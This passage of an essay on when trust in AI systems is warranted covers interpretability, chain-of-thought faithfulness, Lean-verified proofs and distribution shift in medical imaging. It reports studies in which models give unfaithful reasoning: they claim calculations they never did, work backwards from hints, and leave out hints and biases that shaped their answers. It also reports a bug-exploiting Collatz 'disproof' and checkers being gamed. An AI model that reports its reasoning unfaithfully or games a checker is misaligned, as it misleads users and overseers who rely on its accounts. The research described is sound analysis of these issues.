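People also give plausible explanations that don't match what they did, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. But researchers can test a model's mechanism more directly than a shopper's. The part of Claude that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts that volume 36 of a certain journal came out in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped it for the part that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

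The researchers applied the same technique to medical questions. In one, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. The model suggested asking about problems with her vision, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. The question hadn't mentioned pre-eclampsia, but they found the concept active inside the model. When they suppressed it, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

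This could give a doctor some reassurance, because the model seems to have reached its suggestion by a sensible route. In another case, a man had breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposed asking about chest pain and gave a good textbook rationale. The rationale alone gave no reason to doubt that the model had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had.

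### What an explanation has to supply

Suppose the makers of the lung program explain that it marks spots with ragged edges. The explanation has to be *faithful*, meaning it describes what really produces the marks. The makers could test this by smoothing the edges in an image and seeing whether the mark disappears. This test would also spare the doctor Durán's regress of explanations. The explanation also has to cover the cases the doctor cares about. An explanation tested only on large tumours might be wrong about small, early ones.

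The explanation should also predict where the program will fail. If a scar from tuberculosis can have ragged edges too, we should expect false alarms in patients who have had the disease, and the doctor can order another test for them. A success rate doesn't provide this warning, which is especially valuable for errors too rare to appear when the program is tested. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* is a real, small-scale example. It works out how a network added, and uses that to identify a rare kind of sum on which the network was unsafe to use and to explain the cause.

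*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness down further, into four conditions. Each stated step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on a hidden factor. The explanation must include every important cause, though not every detail of the computation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound. This last condition fits awkwardly with the others, because a faithful account of a bad argument would have to be unsound. It is better to treat soundness as a separate question, which we can ask only once we know the account is faithful.

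### Turning explanations into proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations more strictly, by trying to use them to prove that a network would be right at least a certain share of the time. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The networks give each number about 3.4 times the attention weight of the one just below it, then copy the number with the most weight.

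One can prove a network's accuracy without knowing any of this by running it on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs. An explanation shortens the proof because it shows which inputs don't need separate checks. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly matters, the proof doesn't have to cover every order separately.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
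|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's main parts, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A full account of how the network finds the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. If part of the network contributes almost nothing according to the explanation, the proof must still allow for that small contribution doing as much harm as possible. Networks that fitted the explanation more closely got stronger guarantees, even from the same kind of proof. The strength of the guarantee therefore measures how good the explanation is, and people can accept the guarantee without being persuaded by the explanation.

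Gross and colleagues found that small leftover errors are the main obstacle. Suppose a calculation has 100 parts, each of which may be off by 0.01 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be off by about 0.1. But a proof that can't rule out all the errors going in the same direction has to allow for a total error of 1. A large network has many more parts, so the guarantee could easily become worthless.

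A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. That is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody can define a cancer in terms of pixel brightness. Engineers might prove a narrower claim about the lung program, such as that slightly brightening a scan never changes its answer. This would rule out one kind of strange error, but the doctor would still need biopsies to learn how often the program is right.

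### What written reasoning leaves out

Most users will never see a proof or a diagram of a network, but they may see a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. It looks like the explanation the doctor would want from a colleague. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% treated this text as an account of how a model works or relied on it for safety. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

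This reasoning can be faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it working out the square root of 64 along the way. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there.

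To measure how common this is, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. When the answer changes, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025, one group found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose inner workings are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's training method predicted how often it did so better than its size did. When the hint was that someone favoured a certain answer, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time.

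These percentages are less exact than they look. Young notes that three ways of judging the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues mention the criticism that hint-based tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Still, even the best of the 12 models failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that had changed its answer.

Users who read only a model's final answer may miss much of what researchers can see in its private reasoning. A keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers meant for users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap more closely. A keyword is weak evidence that a model has admitted being influenced by a hint, since the model could mention the hint in order to dismiss it.

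Hints are artificial, and a doctor or a bank would worry more about influences nobody planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application at a time and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model gave that detail as a reason. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 loan applications, a sentence saying the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications that were identical except for religion, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

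Either of those two explanations would seem reasonable to a loan officer who saw only that one. You can see the bias only by comparing them, and the effect is so small that you need many such pairs to establish it.

Written reasoning can still be useful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning to see whether later steps would follow them, and found that how much the reasoning affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. A model may rely on what it has written when it needs several steps to reach an answer, but the reasoning may have no effect on an answer the model could give immediately.

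*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. A reliabilist might conclude that the doctor can ignore the model's reasoning and rely on its test score. That would be sensible for cases like those in the test, but people want reasons mostly for help with unusual cases, where a false account of how the model works could mislead them.

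### How readers respond

Readers could protect themselves from bad reasoning if they noticed it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 800 people would notice it. Each saw a picture and short description of a situation, an AI system's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had left some explanations intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

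| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who agreed with the verdict tended to say they would trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error. A confident tone made readers less likely to report errors but left their trust about the same.

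Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement, whatever flaws the reasoning contains. But in their data, average trust fell by a whole point when the reasoning contained an invented detail, so at least part of users' trust depended on the quality of the reasoning. By the causal definition, that part was closer to being warranted.

Missing steps are more worrying, because they lowered trust by less than half a point and most readers reported nothing wrong. Omissions were also the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning from six models. A careful reader could still have noticed a missing step, whereas nothing in the loan decisions would have shown that religion had played a part.

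In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons, because phrases such as "I revise that assumption" make a system seem like a mind worth deferring to. They accept that the reasoning text can still improve answers and help people monitor a model. Barez and colleagues would keep showing it but require separate tests before anyone treats it as an explanation. Barez and colleagues' position seems better for experts, who can check the stated reasons. A doctor who reads that the program found a ragged edge can look at the edge. For a patient who can't check anything, Lack and colleagues are probably right that the reasons persuade more than they inform.

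### How much researchers can see

If a model's own account is unreliable, we have to depend on researchers' accounts, and these are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they studied a simplified replacement for the model and captured only a small part of what the model does. Understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours, according to Anthropic, and the chains of thought in newer models can run to thousands of words.

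Partial insight is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hospital's agent contains some dangerous mechanism, and that a search would find it a quarter of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

A search that found such mechanisms 95% of the time would bring it down to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that finding no problem using their method could justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

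A more recent assessment, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), is discouraging in a different way. It judges explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when someone changes its input. In one case, Gemma, an open model from Google, was asked about a piece of computer code and gave a function's output range as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused Gemma to misinterpret what the code did.

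Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked another AI system to predict whether a given change would alter the model's behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the detail that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. One tool's output made that causal link in 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect.

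Looking inside models may still be useful despite this result. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide something and others had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let the predictor alter the model's internals, the method Nanda and colleagues used to confirm their account of addition. But the explanation of Gemma's mistake came from changing the input and watching the output. For many practical purposes, users may learn more about when a system will fail from such experiments than from current tools for reading its internals.

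### When explaining takes too long

Even if researchers fully understood the lung program, they might not be able to explain it to the doctor. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that explanation can fail even when the explainer is honest, willing and able to communicate perfectly. In the paper's model, explaining an idea means finding a concept both people already have and building a path from it to the new idea. The explainer doesn't know in advance which concepts they share, and has to try them one at a time.

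If the explainer has *N* concepts, of which the listener shares *K*, the average number of attempts is

*N* / (*K* + 1)

If an explainer and a listener share 9 of 1,000 concepts, finding a shared one takes 100 attempts on average, compared with 10 if they share 99. Each attempt takes time, and each failure is a reason to think that they have less in common than they hoped. Eventually it becomes rational to give up, even if the next attempt would have worked. An engineer explaining an algorithm to a doctor might begin with the mathematics of how it combines many small models, and run out of time before thinking to compare it to asking for second opinions, which the doctor would have understood at once. The doctor then has to trust the engineer or do without the system.

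This is a good reason not to make every user's understanding a condition of trust. It doesn't show that any expertise is impossible to explain, because in this model an explainer with enough time always succeeds if they share even one concept with the listener. A certifier could spend months learning what a doctor can't learn in ten minutes, and the doctor could rely on the certifier's judgement. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for understanding, since people who only trust a result can't adapt it to a new situation. For example, a doctor who knows only that the program passed won't know how to adapt its result to a patient with scars.

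The model also assumes that explainers already understand what they are explaining. Often nobody has that understanding of a large AI system. The system's own account may be false, as it was for 36 + 59, and the researchers' account covers only part of what the system does.

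## The output-checking answer: test the product and ignore how it was made

People may be able to check a system's answer even if nobody can explain how the system reached it. Suppose a stranger tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97. It would take you a while to find those factors by hand, but you can multiply them in a minute. If the product is right, you don't need to know how the stranger thinks or whether they guessed.

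This approach works best for mathematical proofs. A proof can be hard to find and still be easy to check, as long as someone writes out every step.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians can write such proofs with programs called proof assistants, the most popular of which is Lean. A proof in Lean starts from a *formal statement*, which is code that defines exactly what the proof has to establish. The *proof object* sets out every step towards it. A small program, the *kernel*, then accepts or rejects each step. A toy proof that 84 is even might have three lines:

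1. If 6 divides a number, then 2 divides it. (Already proved.)
2. 6 divides 84. (By calculation.)
3. Therefore 2 divides 84. (From lines 1 and 2.)

The kernel would accept line 3 because it has a rule that allows the step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". If line 3 were "5 divides 84", the kernel would reject it. The rest of Lean, including any AI that searches for proofs, can make any number of mistakes, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

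A valid proof is useful only if the formal statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean looks the same but allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake would be worse, since it could produce a statement much easier to prove than the intended one.

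### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians used this method to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their field. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note backed by 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge had tried to produce a version people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

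Nobody could have refereed this proof in the usual way. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified it as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. **The statement is right.** It was part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
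2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **Every step is valid.** Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports the results of individual checks. The fastest checker went through about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. Two older checkers gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof. Another reached its time limit on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. So a checker's failure to accept a proof doesn't always mean the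 proof is wrong.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted this version the next day, after a five-hour run. The shorter proof is easier to study, but it only slightly strengthens the case that the theorem is true, because the kernel checks a long proof just as strictly.

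Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could properly explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still depended on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

### What mathematicians still had to trust

They no longer had to trust Claude, but they still had to trust that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is short. For every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no proper value there.) A number theorist can check this quickly, although the statement also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

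Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone told only that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

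A correct formal proof doesn't show that a written version of the argument is correct, either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two didn't correspond. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but a reader could learn a faulty argument for a true result. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof.

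The checkers can have faults too. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that was invalid but that Lean's kernel accepted, because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

The false proof also got past nanoda, an independent checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kumar used an outdated version of nanoda with a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in 1,000, and their faults are unrelated, we might expect both to miss only one in a million. That estimate is reasonable for accidental mistakes, but it doesn't apply to a proof that a person or an AI has built to exploit both faults.

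Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof assistants, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for independent checking to towing a spare car that breaks down when you need it. But de Moura reports that after the Collatz episode, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the AI found.

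Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the first of these, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, so Claude had helped to build a checker for its own work. But nobody had to take Claude's word for con-leche's consistency, because Lean's official kernel had checked the proof of it. The two checkers are not fully independent, since a bug in the kernel could in principle have let through a bad proof about con-leche. Nanoda, which a human programmer wrote separately, helps to reduce that risk.

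The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. It also doesn't cover the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, so Lean's developers wrote a second version in another programming language, which relies on different software. Faulty hardware is a smaller worry, because it would have had to produce the same wrong result on dozens of people's machines.

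### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers began arguing about proofs like this almost 50 years earlier. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the proof to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. Appel said that at an early talk about the proof, people over 40 didn't believe a computer's proof could be correct, while those under 40 didn't believe 700 pages of hand calculations could be.

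Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a new kind of mathematics. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017). Proofs had always been *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through them, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. Mathematicians therefore had to rely on evidence that the computer worked properly, as scientists do with their instruments. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem that people knew *a posteriori*, through experience, and not *a priori*, through reasoning alone.

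Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if I can't follow it, and so is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that calculation had always relied to some extent on experience, whether a person or a machine did it. Appel and Haken's work supports them, since Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that their proof also required people to examine about 10,000 cases by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this, and nobody seemed worried that she might have made a mistake.

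Tyler Burge, who also defended believing rational speakers by default, gave a different answer in 1998. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain it through memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step. She doesn't test her memory first or add a premise to the proof about how reliable it is. Burge thought we are entitled to rely on memory in reasoning unless we have grounds to doubt it, and likewise on a computer that carries out our own reasoning for us. At any moment Appel and Haken could in principle have said which map the computer was considering and what it was doing with it. Relying on a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning.

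Burge contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose reasoning nobody else can follow. The genius's record may be a good reason to believe the next result, but it is the same kind of reason we have for believing a thermometer's reading. Duede and Davey treat today's AI the same way. Suppose a neural network has never misjudged whether a map needs more than four colours, and it approves all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases. We would have strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, but in their view we wouldn't have mathematical knowledge of it.

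They argue that if the AI writes out a full proof and a proof checker goes through it as a person would, we can know the theorem a priori, even if nobody understands the AI or could read the proof. Our knowledge then rests on the checker, which we do understand. They published this more than two years before Alpöge's proof, which fits their description closely.

A checker can meet their condition without thinking like a human, because it only has to follow rules that people have agreed on and can recognise. Hardly anyone thinks in steps as small as a kernel's, and Duede and Davey admit that mathematicians' own proofs contain large leaps. Appel said that his computer succeeded because it was not thinking like a mathematician. We have to be able to understand the checker, but we can understand things that work differently from us, such as the network that added numbers with trigonometry.

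The Collatz episode is a problem for Burge's view. Our entitlement to believe a checker lasts only while we have no reason to doubt it, and after July 2026 everyone who followed Lean had a reason. They responded by fixing the bugs, running several checkers and comparing the results, which is how scientists treat instruments. So Tymoczko seems to have been right that experience plays a part in our confidence. But that doesn't mean our confidence has to be low. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that such theorems are known a posteriori, but still thought a computer's report of a proof could deserve more trust than a person's.

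Another complaint is that a checked proof may leave out what mathematicians most want. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that proofs should be intelligible, so that people can share their ideas and don't have to take anyone's word for the result. The loss of ideas is real, as Rubinstein's unfinished guide shows. Having to take someone's word is less of a problem here, since anyone with a large enough computer can download the Riemann proof and run the checkers. That is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true.

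### When the check is weaker

Most work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. Programmers usually check software by running it on some examples and looking at the results. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes an AI that translated a widely used compression program into Lean. The new version passed its tests, and the AI then proved that the code was correct for every possible input, which no set of tests could have shown.

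Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real programming problems that companies used to compare their models, with automatic tests to check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI said the collection had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, published by the research group Epoch AI that September. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require specific wording for an error message that the problem never mentioned. A model's score could therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because it had been trained on the answers.

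How far we can ignore the source depends on how good the check is. Let *v* be the share of a system's answers that are correct, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that pass the check. If all correct answers pass, then

P(correct | passed) = *v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)*f*)

A system's reliability matters a great deal unless the check on its answers is nearly perfect. Suppose only 1% of a system's answers are correct. If the check passes one wrong answer in a million, about 99.99% of the answers that pass will be correct, so the system's unreliability hardly matters. If the check passes one wrong answer in 20, only about 17% of the answers that pass will be correct. With that weaker check, a system that was right 90% of the time would have about 99.4% of its passing answers correct.

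The source can also affect *f*. A system whose mistakes are accidental will rarely make one that the checker misses, but a system that searches for whatever passes may find one. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, considers the danger theoretical so far. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that he has not seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

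A doctor who checks the lung program's outputs will catch many of its false alarms but few of the cancers it misses, because the doctor can order a biopsy when the program marks a spot but can't order one for every patient whose scan it classifies as clear. Police likewise rarely discover the drugs that a dog fails to smell.

Other answers can't be checked in time to be useful, or can't be checked at all. We learn whether a forecast was right only after the event, when it is too late to act on it. We often never learn whether advice was good. If a patient takes an AI's advice to put off an operation and recovers, nobody can know what would have happened if she had gone ahead. And there may be no agreed answer to whether a letter to a patient is manipulative.

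### Trusting an answer and trusting its source

Trusting one checked answer shouldn't lead us to trust the system that produced it. Suppose an AI attempts 1,000 proofs and ten are valid. A good checker passes only those ten, and the company publishes them. Readers see only correct proofs, even though the system is wrong 99% of the time. That record will badly mislead them if they then ask the system a question and nobody checks the answer. To judge the system, they would need to know about the 990 failures.

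By the causal definition, trust in a checked proof can be warranted even when trust in the AI is not. If an update made Claude much worse at mathematics, fewer of its proofs would pass, but each one that did pass would deserve as much confidence as before. But if an update made the lung program worse, the doctor who relies on last year's trial could be misled.

This protection covers only what the checker examines. Xena recommends running AI-written Lean code in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, because the code could in theory delete the user's files. The people who certified the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an exported copy that couldn't run any code of its own. A mathematician can keep a proof in isolation for as long as the checks take. The hospital's agent can't work in isolation, because its job is to book biopsies and write to patients. A doctor could approve each letter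 before it was sent, but this would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save, and the doctor would still be judging only the letter, not what the agent might do next.

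## How far a track record carries over to new conditions

Nobody can check everything an AI system does, so its users have to treat past results as a guide to future ones. Reliabilists think a good enough record justifies this. Defenders of similarity reply that a record covers only the conditions the system has already operated in. When conditions change, they say, we need another reason to expect success, such as knowing that the system thinks the way we do.

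### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run the lung program on *n* scans and it makes no serious mistakes. Their best estimate of its failure rate is zero, but they would be rash to conclude that it never fails. With no failures, the standard formula for a margin of error gives zero too. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) say in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the formula breaks down here.

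Instead, the testers can ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If the program fails on each scan with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1%.

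*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon who has performed a new operation 30 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10%.

Users may also know something relevant before the tests begin, and one way to include it is to count it as extra trials. Suppose our experience of radiologists in general is worth 27,000 clean scans. A new radiologist who adds 3,000 clean scans then has a limit of 3/30,000, or 0.01%, while a program we knew nothing about would have a limit of 0.1% after the same 3,000-scan test. This illustrates the evidence claim, since other radiologists' record counts in her favour because she resembles them. The program could reach the same limit with another 27,000 clean scans.

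### Cases that nobody tested

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out that the rule assumes independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Suppose the 3,000 scans came from only 100 patients. If a program that misreads one scan of a patient tends to misread the others, the testers have closer to 100 independent trials, and the limit is nearer 3%.

A change in the kind of case does more damage. Say that 1% of the scans in real use come from a new type of scanner that nobody tested, and that the program fails on a share *q* of them. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as

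0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × *q*

If the program fails on every scan from the new machine, its overall failure rate could be about 1.1%, eleven times the limit the testers announced. Testing more scans from the old machines would hardly help, because the overall rate could still be 1% even after three million clean trials. But 300 clean trials on the new machine would limit the failure rate there to 1% and the overall rate to roughly 0.11%.

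The testers wouldn't need to know about the new scanner if they drew their cases at random from real use. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 scans from it, and a program that failed on half of them would make about 15 mistakes. Random sampling therefore covers kinds of case nobody has thought of, but not a scanner that doesn't exist yet or patients at a hospital that hasn't installed the program. Researchers call a difference between the tested cases and the cases in use a *distribution shift*.

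### Learning to recognise the hospital

A program can score lower on X-rays from hospitals it wasn't trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, one neural network trained on X-rays from the first two sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

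Even the score of 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%), so a network could score well on the combined set by detecting which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained another network only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also distinguish the emergency department's X-rays from those taken on the wards every time. The emergency department and the wards used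 scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images.

To test whether such clues explained the drop in Indiana, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source.

| Pneumonia in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | Score at the same two sources | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
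| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a patient's hospital more strongly predicted pneumonia, the networks did better on data from the sources they were trained on and worse on data from Indiana. Someone choosing by the usual test score would have picked the network that did worst at a new hospital.

The Indiana scores are rough estimates because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Moving to a new hospital also doesn't always cause a clear drop in scores. Networks trained on X-rays from a single source did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from their own source.

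*Shortcut learning* means relying on a clue that happens to go with the right answer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* described networks that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such data to contain fewer misleading clues. In 2024, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* noted that developers still often tested programs only on data from the same source as the training data.

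Today's models are far more capable than these old networks. But if the clue is in both the training and test data, a better learner will find it too, and using it will raise its test score. A radiologist would never treat a metal token as a sign of pneumonia, so doctors who assume that a program reads X-rays as they do won't think to check for this. Such clues can therefore lead to strange errors.

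Testing at many hospitals would expose most of these clues, but it would miss any clue that all the hospitals share. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the tube doctors inserted to treat them. A network that detected tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testers can find this fault only if they choose patients at the stage of care when doctors will use the network.

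### Records that grow with every forecast

Weather models get new scores all the time, whereas a medical program may get its main score only once, before hospitals start using it. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's model can give an extra day of warning. The company has an interest in saying so, but anyone can compare a forecast with where the storm went.

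James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, has compared the accuracy of forecasts of storms' paths. Lowry (2026) reports his figures up to early September in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. DeepMind's model had outperformed every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It had also beaten the center's official forecasts. This was the model's second successful season in a row.

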